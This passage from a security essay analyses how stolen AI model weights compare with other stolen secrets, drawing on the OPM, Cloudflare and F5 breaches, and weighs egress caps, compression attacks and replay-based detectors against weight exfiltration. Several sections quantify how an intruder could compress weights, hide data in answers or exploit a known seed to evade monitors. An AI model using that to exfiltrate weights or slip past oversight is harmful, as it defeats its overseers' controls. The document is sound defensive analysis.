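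Nobody can be issued new fingerprints. Tom's Hardware's *House Oversight Committee Blames Former OPM Leadership* suggests that the stolen prints should probably never be used as proof of identity again. That would protect systems that use fingerprints to log people in, but it wouldn't stop another government from using the prints to recognize an intelligence officer who travels under a false name.

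### Where model weights belong

The owner of stolen model weights cannot revoke them, because the copy runs on the thief's own computers. Whether the weights lose value over time or count as a permanent loss depends on what the thief wants them for.

For a rival company trying to catch up, stolen model weights lose value as newer models appear, much as a stolen business plan does when the market changes. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, never completed AISI's Zero Energy attack, while the newer GPT-6 Astra completed it every time. Someone who had stolen Sol's weights would have fallen behind anyone with access to Astra's.

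But Sol's weights would still do everything they could do on the day of the theft. A thief who wants to attack hospitals only needs a model good enough to break into their systems, even if better models exist, so the danger falls only as defenses improve. Companies can patch the software flaws a stolen model can find, though hospitals may be slow to install the patches. If a model could help someone make a weapon, there might be no similar fix.

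Stolen model weights, like stolen personnel files, can become more valuable after the theft. The thief may train the copy further or connect it to better tools, and computing power may get cheaper. The theft matters much less once anyone can legally download an equally capable model with no restrictions, but the owner doesn't control when that happens, and for some abilities such a release would itself be a bad outcome.

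Weights therefore fall between the second and third rows of the table. The commercial advantage they give a thief fades, perhaps within a year or two, but any dangerous ability they provide remains a threat until the world has a defense against it. An owner who does not know how long that will take should plan as if the loss were permanent.

### The arithmetic of repeated containment

Suppose a company suffers five independent intrusions while a secret still matters, and has a 90 percent chance of containing each one. The chance that it contains all five is 0.9⁵, or about 59 percent, so the chance of at least one loss is about 41 percent.

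The same defense looks much better when the damage can be repaired. If one intrusion in ten escapes containment and each of those stops a service for two days, five intrusions cause an average of one day of downtime (5 × 0.1 × 2). Once the service is running again, the company has everything it had before. When the target is a secret, the first failure may destroy nearly all of its value, and containing later intrusions does not restore it.

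| Chance of containing each intrusion | Chance of a loss in one intrusion | In five | In twenty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 41% | 88% |
| 95% | 5% | 23% | 64% |
| 99% | 1% | 5% | 18% |

To keep the risk over five intrusions to about 5 percent, the company needs about a 99 percent chance of containing each one. Nobody has measured such a rate for a real network facing state intruders, so all of these percentages are illustrative.

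The assumption that the five intrusions are independent is questionable. If one hidden flaw decides the outcome of all five, the company contains either all of them or none, and the chance of a loss is 10 percent, the same as for a single intrusion. Defenders also learn from intrusions, as OPM did when it improved its monitoring after the first one and eventually caught X2 with the new tools. If the chance of containment rises by two percentage points each time, from 90 percent to 98, the risk over five intrusions falls from 41 percent to 27.

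Attackers also learn. If the first intruder steals the manuals and the chance of containing each of the next four intruders drops to 80 percent, the risk rises to 63 percent. At OPM, both defenders and attackers learned to some extent. The agency's new tools came too late to save the files, and the manuals X1 stole may have arrived in time to help X2.

The longer a secret matters, the more intrusions can expose it while it is still sensitive. At one intrusion a year and a 90 percent chance of containing each one, a personnel file that stays sensitive for 30 years has a 96 percent chance of being stolen in that time. Model weights that matter for only two years have a 19 percent chance. The shorter period helps the model's owner if the old weights become harmless as well as outdated. But the company will have a new model to guard by then, so its chance of losing at least one model keeps growing.

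### What a delay is worth

A defense that eventually fails can still be useful because it delays the thief. The benefit depends on how fast the secret loses value. If a model's commercial lead halves every six months, someone who steals the weights a year late gets a quarter of the advantage. For a personnel file that stays useful for 30 years, a year's delay removes only about 3 percent of its useful life.

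The calculation for the model assumes that the thief gets last year's weights. An intruder who needs a year to reach the storage system will copy whatever is there by then, which is probably the newest model. The owner has still gained a year without a loss, which may help a great deal if others use the time to prepare for what the model can do. But the theft may do as much harm as an earlier one would have, or more if the newer model is more dangerous.

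A delay helps most when defenders use it to find the intruder. After the Big Bang, OPM had another 37 days before X2 began to copy the background files, but the extra time didn't help because OPM believed it had removed the only intruder.

### What a partial copy is worth

The other reply is that a thief needs nearly all of a model's weights, whereas each personnel record is useful by itself. If OPM had stopped X2 halfway through the background files, X2 would still have had complete information on roughly ten million people. A model runs its calculations through each layer of weights in turn, so a copy missing half its layers would not work. Defenders who cut off the 44-hour transfer described earlier when it was half finished would leave the thief with very little.

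A thief with an incomplete copy might still be able to repair a small gap with further training, and the copy could reveal the model's architecture. An intruder who gets back in can also steal the rest. The owner can make that harder by switching to a separately trained model between the two attempts, because halves of different models do not work together. A light update might not be enough, since it may change the model so little that the old and new halves are still compatible.

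Still, the reply is stronger than the argument from delay. On that reply, defenders can still contain an intrusion after the copying has begun, which an agency with millions of separate records can't do. If that raises the chance of containment from 90 percent to 95, the risk of failing to contain at least one of five intrusions falls from 41 percent to 23. But the defenders have to act within those 44 hours, and OPM didn't notice X2 until 286 days after the intruder began copying the background files.

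## Intruders in the source code systems of Cloudflare and F5

Source code is the text programmers write, which computers turn into a working program. Like personnel files or model weights, it cannot become secret again once someone has copied it. In November 2023 a state intruder reached the source code of Cloudflare, which runs a worldwide network for delivering and protecting websites. Another state intruder broke into F5, a maker of network equipment, probably around the same time. Cloudflare noticed its intruder after nine days, but F5 did not learn of its own until August 2025.

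### The four credentials that Cloudflare missed

Cloudflare's employees log in through Okta, which runs identity providers for other businesses. An intrusion at Okta in October 2023 exposed thousands of Cloudflare's credentials, and Cloudflare set out to replace them all. Prince, Graham-Cumming and Bourzikas admit in the company's own report, *Thanksgiving 2023 security incident*, that Cloudflare missed four. One was a token that gave remote access to its Atlassian system, which includes the company's wiki, bug database and source code store. The other three belonged to service accounts. One had administrator rights over the bug database, another could access the source code store, and the third led to an isolated environment in Amazon's cloud.

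Staff had left these four credentials alone because they wrongly believed that nothing used them. If nothing had used them, staff should have deleted them, since doing so would have broken nothing.

It is hard to replace that many credentials without missing a few. A company that has 5,000 to replace and handles each one correctly 99.9 percent of the time will miss five on average, and its chance of missing none is below 1 percent. Credentials that expire automatically are safer because they stop working even if someone forgets to replace them.

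### Ten days inside Cloudflare

The intruder first used the stolen credentials on 14 November (UTC), almost four weeks after the Okta breach.

| November 2023 | What the intruder did |
|---|---|
| 14 | Failed to log in to Cloudflare's Okta system and its dashboard, but entered the isolated Amazon environment |
| 15–16 | Entered the wiki and the bug database, and created an account that looked like an employee's |
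| 17–21 | Mostly stayed away, apart from apparent checks that the access still worked |
| 22, 14:18 | Installed Sliver, a program for controlling a machine remotely, on the Atlassian server |
| 22–23 | Viewed 120 code repositories and packed 76 of them into archives |
| 23, 15:58 | Added a stolen service account to a group of administrators |
| 24, 10:44 | Last known activity |

The intruder opened only 202 of the wiki's 194,100 pages and 36 of about two million bug reports. The intruder searched for terms including "secret" and "token". One of the opened reports described Cloudflare's response to the Okta breach, the source of the stolen credentials the intruder was using.

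The 76 repositories mostly concerned backups, remote access, employees' identities and the management of the global network. The intruder copied them to the Atlassian server. Cloudflare could not determine whether the copies then left its network, so it assumed they had.

Cloudflare's logs show that the intruder tried and failed to enter other systems, including those that build and release its software, configure its network and send alerts. Prince and colleagues attribute these failures to access controls, firewall rules and physical security keys, which an intruder cannot copy along with a password. The intruder did get into the Amazon environment, but it had no connection to the global network or to customer data. Cloudflare saw no evidence that the intruder reached customer databases, encryption keys or AI models.

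In the failed attempt that came closest to succeeding, the intruder tried to enter a server in a new data center in São Paulo by exploiting Cloudflare's failure to enforce a network access rule it had written. The server still denied access. NIST's technique of Coordinated Protection, which puts several safeguards in an intruder's way, is meant for this kind of mistake.

On Thanksgiving Day, the change to the administrator group set off an automatic alert within two minutes. Analysts began to investigate 12 minutes later, disabled the service account by 16:35 and found the fake employee account by 17:23. At 21:31 they blocked the intruder's known addresses. But Sliver remained on the server until 11:59 the next morning, and the intruder's last known activity was 13 hours after the block.

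The intruder controlled the server remotely for 44 hours and 26 minutes, from the installation of Sliver to the last known activity. That is almost exactly the time needed to copy two terabytes of weights in the earlier example. Few companies would respond faster on a holiday, yet the intruder could have stolen a model that was accessible from that server.

### What the intruder took from F5

F5's main product family, BIG-IP, is a set of devices and programs that organizations place in front of their applications to distribute traffic and block attacks. One of them, Access Policy Manager, controls who may use an application, much as Google's access proxy does. RH-ISAC's *F5 States Threat Actors Accessed Undisclosed BIG-IP Flaws and Source Code* reports that F5 has 23,000 customers, including 48 of the 50 largest US companies.

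F5 disclosed the intrusion to investors on 15 October 2025. According to F5's *Form 8-K* (2025), the company learned on 9 August that a state intruder had gained access to its systems, and later found that the access was "long-term, persistent". The intruder had reached the environment where engineers develop BIG-IP and the platform where they share technical knowledge. The stolen files contained portions of BIG-IP's source code and information about vulnerabilities that F5 was still working on. Some files described how a small percentage of customers had set up their equipment. On 12 September, the US Justice Department had approved a delay in disclosure, so customers heard about the theft 67 days after F5 learned of the intruder.

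F5 did not explain in the filing how the intruder got in or how the company found out. Unnamed people whom F5 had briefed told Bloomberg, in a report carried by Insurance Journal (2025), that the intruder entered in late 2023 through F5's own software. The company had left that software vulnerable and exposed to the internet, against the advice it gives customers. The intruder then moved to F5's VMware systems, which run virtual machines, and did almost nothing for more than a year. One of the people said this tactic works against companies that delete their logs after about a year.

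The same report identifies the malware as BRICKSTORM and attributes the intrusion to hackers backed by the Chinese government. A Chinese official called the accusation groundless, and CISA officials declined to name a country, according to The Record. F5 would not comment on the report. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), also citing unnamed sources, reported that F5 had told customers the intruder was in its systems for at least 12 months. That is consistent with the intruder entering in late 2023, which would make the intrusion about 20 months long.

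### What F5's customers had to do

CISA issued an emergency directive to civilian federal agencies on the day F5 disclosed the breach. CyberScoop covered it under the headline *CISA warns of imminent risk posed by thousands of F5 products*. In the directive, reproduced in CERT-Renater's *Note d'Information No. 2025/VULN703* (2025), CISA warns that the thief could search the stolen code for flaws and write attacks that exploit them. A successful attack could expose passwords and keys stored on a BIG-IP device and help the intruder move through the customer's network.

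Agencies had to find every BIG-IP device they owned and check whether outsiders could reach its management interface, the connection that administrators use to configure it. They had one week to install updates for the main products and until 31 October for the rest. They also had to disconnect public-facing devices that F5 no longer supported, unless they reported a critical need to keep them. They had to send CISA a full inventory by 3 December. FedRAMP's *Responding to CISA Emergency Directive 26-01* (2025) asked cloud companies that serve the government to take similar steps.

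The directive made an exception for devices whose management interface administrators could reach only through a jump host on a separate network. Agencies could update those devices on their regular schedule. Earlier work on segmentation thus gave these agencies more time to deal with flaws that neither CISA nor F5 could yet list.

A week after the disclosure, customers had downloaded the new versions 24,000 times, according to F5's *Lessons we are learning from our security incident* (2025). That suggests a quick response, but customers may not have installed the updates they downloaded, and one customer may own hundreds of devices.

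### Attacks on BIG-IP in 2026

F5 stated in October 2025 that it knew of no undisclosed flaw that would let an attacker run code remotely. But it had misclassified one of the flaws it disclosed that day, CVE-2025-53521 in Access Policy Manager, as one that could only interrupt service. NCSC's *CVE-2025-53521 affecting F5 Big-IP Access Policy Manager* (2026), an alert from New Zealand's government, reported that the flaw had been reclassified as remote code execution. Help Net Security's *Attackers are exploiting RCE vulnerability in BIG-IP APM systems (CVE-2025-53521)* (2026) reported that by late March 2026 attackers were using the flaw without needing to log in. Customers who had relied on the original rating may have seen little reason to patch quickly.

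In September 2026 the security company Sophos described malware built for these devices. F5 has linked related activity to the same flaw. Help Net Security's *Hackers deploy Linux rootkit on F5 BIG-IP APM devices* (2026) explains that the malware hides a web shell in the device's memory and leaves the files on disk unchanged, so a scan of those files may find nothing. A related component can also carry the infection into new versions of BIG-IP, so a customer who updated an infected device might not have removed the intruder.

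That same month F5 patched another flaw in Access Policy Manager that attackers were already exploiting. According to The Hacker News' *F5 Patches Critical BIG-IP APM Zero-Day Exploited for Unauthenticated RCE* (2026), it affected devices that act as OAuth authorization servers, which issue access tokens to other programs.

These attacks are what CISA feared, but they do not prove that anyone used the stolen code. Attackers had often targeted BIG-IP before the theft, and anyone can buy a device and study it. The owner of stolen model weights could be similarly unsure whether anyone had used them, because a thief can run the copy in private.

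### The two intrusions side by side

| | Cloudflare | F5 |
|---|---|---|
| Time from entry to discovery | Nine days | At least 12 months, and about 20 by the press account |
| Means of detection | Automatic alert about a new administrator | Not explained in F5's filing |
| Reach | Wiki, bug database, code store and one isolated cloud environment | BIG-IP development environment and engineering knowledge platform |
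| What left the network | Possibly 76 code repositories | Portions of BIG-IP code, details of unfixed flaws and some customer information |
| Basis of the company's account | Logs from the first probe onward, with a review by CrowdStrike | "Available logs", with outside investigators and two reviews of the code |

Both accounts come largely from the victims and the firms they hired. By contrast, a congressional committee questioned witnesses about the OPM breach, and a government board did the same for Microsoft's. CISA's directive describes the theft from F5 in much the same terms as F5's filing and does not mention any investigation by CISA.

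Cloudflare sells zero trust products, and in its report it credits them with limiting the damage. It also discloses embarrassing details, such as the four credentials it missed and the rule that nobody enforced, which makes the rest of the report more believable. CrowdStrike, a security company, found nothing Cloudflare had missed, although CrowdStrike presumably worked from many of the same logs.

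F5, which has a legal duty not to mislead investors, says carefully that it has "no evidence" that the intruder altered its products or reached its customer support system, cloud services or NGINX web server software. The strength of that assurance depends on how far back the evidence goes. If the intruder entered in November 2023 and F5 kept its logs for a year, the surviving records would begin nine months after the break-in. The evidence about altered code is stronger, because reviewers from the security firms NCC Group and IOActive could examine the code itself.

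### Architecture, luck, speed and purpose

Prince and colleagues compare zero trust to the bulkheads that keep a leak from sinking a whole ship. The failed logins support the comparison, since the stolen credentials worked on the systems they were made for but got the intruder no further into Cloudflare's production network. Some boundaries may have held at F5 too, or the intruder may have had no interest in what lay behind them. F5's security chief, Christopher Burger, conceded that the company's controls were "uneven".

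But Cloudflare's architecture did not protect the source code, because the intruder used a working credential for the code store. The intruder opened only 1 percent of the repositories, but this may have been by choice, since Prince and colleagues do not say whether the account could have opened the others.

Cloudflare was partly lucky to detect the intruder. By its timeline, the intruder created a fake employee account, installed Sliver and archived 76 repositories before any alert brought in the security team. That alert came when the intruder added an account to an administrator group, a step that a more cautious intruder might have skipped, since the account already had administrator rights over the bug database. Cloudflare deserves credit for having the alert and answering it within minutes, whereas staff at the federal agency that CISA tested often left alerts unread.

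Early discovery also preserves evidence. Cloudflare was investigating events less than two weeks old, so it could count the wiki pages the intruder had opened. F5 had to reconstruct an intrusion that may have begun almost two years earlier.

The intruders' purposes probably affected the outcomes as much as the defenses did. Cloudflare believes its intruder wanted lasting access to the global network and read the code to find a way in. If so, the attack failed. An intruder who wanted only those 76 repositories may have got everything it wanted, and would have had less reason to try the other systems or add an administrator. F5's intruder seems to have wanted the code and the list of flaws, and could wait for them.

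Cloudflare's architecture therefore probably explains why the intrusion did not spread, but not why it was short. The code store is the more relevant part of the case for an owner of model weights, because a valid credential was enough to access it.

### The cost of rebuilding

Cloudflare evicted the intruder on 24 November, then moved much of its technical staff onto a project called "Code Red". The urgent phase ran from 27 November to 5 January, about four times as long as the intrusion. During that time Cloudflare:

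- replaced every production credential, more than 5,000 in all;
- examined 4,893 systems for traces of the intruder;
- reinstalled and restarted every machine in its global network;
- physically separated its test systems.

It also sent the equipment from the São Paulo data center back to the manufacturers, who found nothing. Cloudflare replaced the hardware anyway.

Most of this work was on machines that the intruder had apparently never entered. Cloudflare reasoned that its logs might have missed something and that the intruder now had technical documents that could help with a second attempt. Doing this requires a company to reinstall its whole network without stopping its service, which many companies could not do.

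F5's published repairs are less drastic. The company replaced credentials, tightened access and automated more of its patching, according to RH-ISAC. It also began running CrowdStrike's detection software on the BIG-IP devices at the edge of its own corporate network. NCC Group's code review, one of the checks for tampering with the product, took 76 consultants a combined 551 working days.

F5's *Annual Report 2025* lists $3 million in costs from the incident, but the financial year ended on 30 September, before the breach became public. F5's shares fell more than 10 percent on 16 October. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), F5 then warned that sales would suffer while customers dealt with their own systems, though it thought demand would otherwise have supported mid-single-digit growth. It forecast growth of 0 to 4 percent, compared with 10 percent the year before, according to Hagens Berman's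 *FFIV INVESTOR ALERT* (2026). Hagens Berman, a law firm, was seeking shareholders for a lawsuit over the breach, so it had an interest in making the damage look large.

Source code is more useful to a thief in some businesses than in others. Cloudflare runs its programs on its own machines and publishes much of its code, so it worried mainly about any passwords and flaws in the 76 repositories. It could replace the passwords and repair the flaws itself. F5 can do less to limit the harm, though more than the owner of stolen model weights could. Its programs run on its customers' equipment, so each customer remains exposed until it installs a repair, and the thief can keep searching the stolen code for flaws that F5 has not found.

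## Limits and checks on data leaving servers that hold model weights

An egress limit would have done little to protect the source code at Cloudflare or F5, because code, like most secrets, takes up little space. Suppose a company limits a network to sending out 10 gigabytes a day. That is enough for almost 40 million copies of a 256-byte signing key. The 60,000 emails that Storm-0558 took from the State Department would use about half of a day's allowance if they averaged 75 kilobytes each. But 1,000 gigabytes of model weights would take 100 days to copy, even if the thief used the whole allowance and left none for the company's customers.

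A partial copy of a model is of little use to an intruder. If the limit on outbound data holds, a company therefore has much longer to find an intruder on its inference servers than a ministry has to find one in its email system, where even a few stolen messages can be useful.

### Greenblatt's 2024 proposal

Ryan Greenblatt argued for capping the total data that inference servers may send out in *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, published in 2024 by Redwood Research, an AI safety research organization. The cap would be low enough that an intruder who controlled all the servers still could not get the weights out over the network. Because the servers must answer customers within the same cap, the proposal works best if all the answers a model gives over its lifetime take up less space than the model itself, or not much more.

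Greenblatt thought this plausible for a company's best model. Language models read and write text in tokens, and a common rule is to train on about 20 tokens per parameter, which is one of the numbers in the weights. He expected the model to handle at most ten to a hundred times as much text in use as in training, and possibly less, because a company that expected heavier use would do better to spend more on training. Much of the text is customers' prompts, which enter the data center and never have to leave. He was less hopeful about cheaper models, which companies build to answer huge numbers of requests.

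The company can also compress answers before they leave. It puts a weaker model, one whose theft it could accept, on both sides of the cap. Inside, a program compares the strong model's answer with the weaker model's predictions and sends only the information needed to correct them. The weaker model outside then rebuilds the full answer. Plain text takes about 32 bits per token, and Greenblatt hoped to reach 0.1. Fabien Roger tested the idea on small models and got below one bit, but not near 0.1. Training the strong model to write more predictably might reduce the number of bits further.

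Greenblatt guessed that the weights of a future GPT-6 would fill 100,000 gigabytes, and imagined the model writing a short book of 100,000 tokens for each of the eight billion people on Earth. As plain text, the books would take up 32 times as much space as the weights. Compressed to one bit per token, they would take up the same space as the weights, and at 0.1 bits per token, a tenth as much. But if the weights filled only 1,000 gigabytes, the books would take up ten times as much space as the weights even at 0.1 bits per token.

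Greenblatt estimated about a 25 percent chance that a company could use the scheme, fairly cheaply, to make theft impossible without breaching the data center's physical security. He thought it about 60 percent likely that limiting uploads and compressing answers would be a useful line of defense. These are one informed person's guesses, and he wrote that he was not a security expert and that no expert had reviewed the post.

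### Counting bytes on a cable

A cap is simple to enforce. A device counts the bytes passing through a cable and stops the traffic when the day's total reaches the limit. Unlike the federal agency's tools, which missed the red team's 8 gigabytes, the device does not have to detect suspicious transfers.

Redwood Research describes a data center with thick concrete walls and one entrance for people, power and cables. Splitters in the fiber-optic cables send the same signal to several independent data counters. If the counters were made by different processes, one hidden backdoor would be less likely to disable them all. They could show their totals on an attached screen, with no internet connection. Guards search everyone who leaves, and maintenance staff work in groups of five and watch one another.

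The cable can also enforce a limit. A line that can physically carry only one megabit per second moves at most 10.8 gigabytes a day. Even if every counter failed, a thief would still need about three months to copy 1,000 gigabytes. Data coming in can use faster cables, ideally ones that can only carry data inward.

A company could instead set an alarm for unusually large volumes of outgoing data, but this would let a patient thief take more. If the servers normally send out between 6 and 9 gigabytes a day and the alarm goes off at 10, an intruder could add almost 4 gigabytes on a quiet day. Someone also has to respond to the alarm in time, and the defenders at the infrastructure operator were hours too late.

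The alarm is more sensitive if it compares the amount of data the company recorded sending to customers with the amount that left over the cable. If the company's records show 8 gigabytes of answers and the counter on the cable shows 9, one gigabyte is unaccounted for. To avoid that discrepancy, an intruder has to hide the weights inside the answers.

### How many days a theft takes

The time needed to steal a model under a cap is:

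days to steal = size of the weights ÷ (compression factor × usable share × daily cap)

The compression factor is how many times smaller the thief can make the weights before sending them. The usable share is the fraction of the cap that the thief can use without anyone noticing. If the weights are 1,000 gigabytes, the cap is 10 gigabytes a day and the usable share is 10 percent, the theft takes 1,000 ÷ (1 × 0.1 × 10), or 1,000 days, without compression. Fourfold compression cuts this to 250 days.

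An intruder who needs 250 days to steal the weights would be about halfway done after 122 days, the median dwell time for espionage. One who stayed for 393 days, the average for BRICKSTORM, would finish with months to spare. Volt Typhoon stayed in some victims' networks for five years, which would be long enough even for a theft that takes 1,000 days.

A stolen copy that takes 1,000 days to extract would probably have little commercial value left, but one that takes 250 days could still be valuable. Any dangerous abilities the model has may still be dangerous after either delay. The owner can get more protection by replacing the model with a separately trained one every 200 days and deleting the old weights. An intruder who needs 250 days to copy the weights would then have to start again after each replacement.

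The cap must also be high enough to serve customers. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, assume that an average customer receives ten pages of text a day, or about 30 kilobytes. A cap of 10 gigabytes a day would serve about 330,000 such customers. A service with 100 million would send out 3,000 gigabytes a day, three times the size of the weights. Compressing the answers to one bit per token would reduce this to about 83 gigabytes, but a cap that high would let an attacker steal the weights in 120 days instead of 1,000. Serving all 100 million customers under the 10-gigabyte cap would require compression to about 0.1 bits per token, the rate Greenblatt hopes for.

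Images, audio and video take up far more data than text. By the same study's estimates, one image adds 1.5 megabytes, half an hour of speech about 29 megabytes, and half an hour of video more than a gigabyte. A company can generate these on separate machines so the servers holding the language model send out only text. The image and video models would then need their own limits if their weights were also worth protecting.

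### How much compression helps the thief

Companies already compress model weights two- to fourfold to make the models cheaper to run, but their methods have to leave the model ready to use. A thief can compress the weights further, because a stolen copy that needs more training before it works well is still far cheaper than a new model.

Brown and colleagues compressed Qwen2-1.5B, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, from 16 bits per parameter to 1.15. They call this sixteenfold compression, although 16 divided by 1.15 is closer to 14. After further training on about 0.01 percent as much text as the original training used, the model scored 54.9 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects, down from 56.5 percent before compression.

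A model with 7 billion parameters did worse. At about tenfold compression, its score fell from 70.5 to 48.5 percent, though it received only a twentieth as much retraining. The paper's largest compression figure, 160-fold, comes from Llama-3-70B, for which Brown and colleagues measured how closely the compressed numbers matched the originals but did not fully test what a restored copy could do. It is therefore uncertain how far a thief could compress a frontier model. The thief would also gain less from compression if the owner already stores the weights in compressed form.

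To estimate the effect on theft, the study assumes a model of 3,600 gigabytes, 32-fold compression and a usable share of 10 percent. The intruder controls up to 200,000 of the service's 100 million accounts and can receive data only through them. With those upper values, the study's formula gives these times:

| What each account receives daily | Time without compression | Time with 32-fold compression |
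|---|---|---|
| Ten pages of text | 6,000 days | 188 days |
| Text and one image | 118 days | 4 days |
| Text, one image and half an hour of speech | 6 days | About 4 hours |

The row with one image matches the study's main conclusion, that compression can cut the time needed to steal the weights from months to days. The type of output matters at least as much as the compression, since adding a single image makes the theft about fifty times faster.

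The study also assumes that defenders have a 0.1 percent chance of detecting the theft each day. An intruder who needs 188 days then has an 83 percent chance of finishing. If the daily chance of detection were 1 percent, that would fall to 15 percent. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that in their model, a more active intruder is no easier to detect. The model also leaves out the computing needed to compress the weights on the victim's own servers, which might attract attention.

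Extra training, one of three defenses tested, made a small model only 3 to 10 percent harder to compress. Another defense was to regularly rearrange the weights, without changing the model's answers, so that pieces stolen on different days would not fit together. Greenblatt had suggested a version of this. An attacker could easily undo the rearrangement for one layer, though recovering a whole model this way seemed much harder.

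Brown and colleagues preferred a forensic watermark, a hidden pattern in the weights that records where and when a copy was made. They could add one to a layer in a tenth of a second, and it survived further training on 1.2 million tokens. That was a mild test, since they used a billion tokens to restore the smaller Qwen2 model, and they did not deliberately try to remove the watermark. The watermark would not prevent a theft, but an owner who found a stolen copy could use it to learn which server the copy came from.

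### Replaying a sample of the answers

Replay checks are meant to detect model weights hidden in ordinary answers. A server that hides data in an answer has to change what the model would otherwise have written, so a trusted second server can run the same request and look for any difference (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025, *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*).

A model normally chooses each token partly at random, so two honest runs would usually produce different answers. A computer generates these random choices from a starting number called a seed. With the same seed, the second server can repeat the same choices. The check has four steps:

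1. The gateway between the inference servers and the customers logs every request, its answer and its seed.
2. A secret random process selects some of the logged answers.
3. An isolated verification server runs the selected requests on a trusted copy of the model. For each token in the answer, it estimates how likely an honest server would have been to choose it.
4. The security team investigates if too many tokens are unlikely.

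The verification server can process a finished answer all at once, which is typically three to ten times faster than writing it token by token. It also needs to check only a small sample of answers. If a service sends out a terabyte a day in 2-kilobyte answers, or 500 million of them, and an intruder has altered 1 percent, a random sample of 100,000 would contain about 1,000 altered answers.

Rinberg and colleagues tested the method on four models with 500 prompts from a collection of real conversations. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has 30 billion parameters, they calculated that an intruder could use less than 0.5 percent of the traffic's capacity without being detected. At that rate, stealing a one-terabyte model from a service that sends out about a terabyte a day would take more than 200 days instead of about one. The researchers expect a real intruder to get out less data than this upper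 limit allows, but they measured the limit on ordinary prompts, and an intruder might find prompts whose responses can hide more data.

The next table applies their result to the earlier example of 1,000 gigabytes and a cap of 10 gigabytes a day.

| Compression by the thief | Days to steal, 10% usable share | Days to steal, 0.5% usable share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 20,000 |
| Fourfold | 250 | 5,000 |
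| Sixteenfold | 63 | 1,250 |
| Hundredfold | 10 | 200 |

With sixteenfold compression and no replay check, stealing the weights takes about half the median espionage dwell time. The replay check extends the theft to more than three years. With the check in place, even hundredfold compression, which nobody has fully tested, would leave defenders more than six months.

The paper gives its false-alarm rate as 1 percent in one place and 0.01 percent in another. If the rate applies to single tokens, an honest 500-token answer would contain five false alarms on average at the higher rate. At the lower rate, about one such answer in 20 would contain a false alarm. A company would need to know which rate is right before deciding how many investigators to hire.

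The design also assumes that the verification server is trustworthy and that the intruder cannot alter the log, predict the sample or send information by another route, such as the timing of messages. The verification server holds another full copy of the weights, so it needs at least as much protection as the servers it checks.

### Why honest servers sometimes disagree

Two honest servers can give different answers even with the same seed, because computers round the results of their calculations and the effect depends on the order of the steps. For example, a calculator that keeps only three digits gives 100 for (100 + 0.4) + 0.4, because it rounds each sum down to 100, but gives 101 for 100 + (0.4 + 0.4). AI chips add up very long lists of numbers, often in an order that depends on how many requests they are handling at once. The resulting tiny difference can change which token the server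 chooses when two are almost equally likely.

Rinberg and colleagues found that rounding could change about 2 percent of tokens in their experiments. A replay check has to tolerate some mismatches, or it would constantly flag uncompromised servers. That tolerance also lets an intruder's changes go undetected if they look like rounding differences, so the amount of harmless variation determines how much data can leak unnoticed. A company could reduce the variation by making its servers calculate in a fixed order, though this would probably slow them down.

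### Adding up evidence over many answers

Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, measured this variation on four models. Between 0.40 and 1.75 percent of an honest server's tokens differed from the replay, and between 41 and 87 percent of complete answers contained at least one mismatch. Flagging every answer with a mismatch would therefore produce too many false alarms to be useful.

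A patient intruder may leave too little evidence to detect in any one answer, so the method combines evidence from many. But repeated testing also produces more false alarms. If a test has a 1 percent chance of a false alarm on each honest answer, it has a 92 percent chance of raising at least one false alarm over 250 honest answers.

Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues avoid this with a running score that starts at 1. They first measure how often honest answers contain mismatches that rounding is unlikely to explain. Once answers with these mismatches become more frequent than normal, the program raises the score for each answer that contains one and lowers it for each answer that doesn't.

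Suppose 20 percent of honest answers contain a mismatch of this kind. The program could triple the score after each of these answers and halve it after each of the others. For an honest server, the average multiplier is 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 1, so the score does not grow on average. If an intruder raises the share of mismatched answers to 80 percent, the score typically passes 200 after seven or eight answers.

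An honest server's score is like the money of a gambler who starts with one dollar and plays only fair games. The gambler has at most a one-in-200 chance of ever reaching 200 dollars, however long the games go on, so an alarm set at a score of 200 has at most a 0.5 percent chance of ever going off falsely. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues allow another 0.5 percent for the possibility that they underestimated the normal rate of mismatches, for a total of 1 percent.

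The test used 1,000 sequences of 250 answers for each model, drawn repeatedly from the same 250 test answers. In every sequence, the method detected an intruder who did not know the seed, after a median of 6 to 14 answers depending on the model. It raised no false alarms. An intruder who knew the seed could imitate harmless variation more closely and often escaped detection. The next table shows how often the method caught that intruder at three rates of leaking data.

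| Model | Caught at the lowest rate | Caught at the middle rate | Caught at the highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0% | 46% | 100% |
| Qwen3-32B | 6% | 100% | 100% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 0% | 0% | 2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0% | 0% | 0% |

OLMoE-1B-7B and Qwen3-30B-A3B are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parts for each token. Honest servers running them produced three to four times as many mismatches as honest servers running the other two models, which makes the intruder's mismatches harder to spot. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues caution that four models are too few to show that this design is the cause.

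They also tested the 2025 rule by sounding an alarm at the first token in its most serious category. The alarm went off in nearly every honest sequence and never caught the intruder who did not know the seed. The 2025 paper let each company decide how to combine results from single tokens, so this tested one strict way to apply the rule.

On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the undetected intruder leaked up to 0.03 bits per token. At that rate, leaking 1,000 gigabytes would take about 260 trillion tokens. Redwood Research cites a claim by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that the company generated about 100 billion words a day. An intruder who received all of those words would need more than five years, or about four months if the data were compressed sixteenfold. Brown and colleagues assume that the intruder receives only 0.2 percent of the traffic, in which case stealing even the compressed data would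 take well over a century.

A 256-bit encryption key, however, could leak in fewer than 9,000 tokens, or about 17 answers of 500 tokens each. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not stop the theft of small secrets. The company should therefore keep keys and passwords off the inference servers where it can.

The harmless variation may be larger in a real service. The test servers handled one request at a time, while commercial servers handle many together, and Rinberg and colleagues call this batching the most common source of numerical noise. Operators may also have to measure the normal rate again whenever the software, the hardware or the kinds of questions customers ask change.

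The company has to take the measurement when it knows the server is uncompromised, which is difficult if it assumes a breach. If an intruder is already altering answers, the program will learn to treat the alterations as normal. An isolated machine with the same hardware and software would give a safer baseline, as long as the company could reproduce the workload of a real service.

### What Anthropic has disclosed

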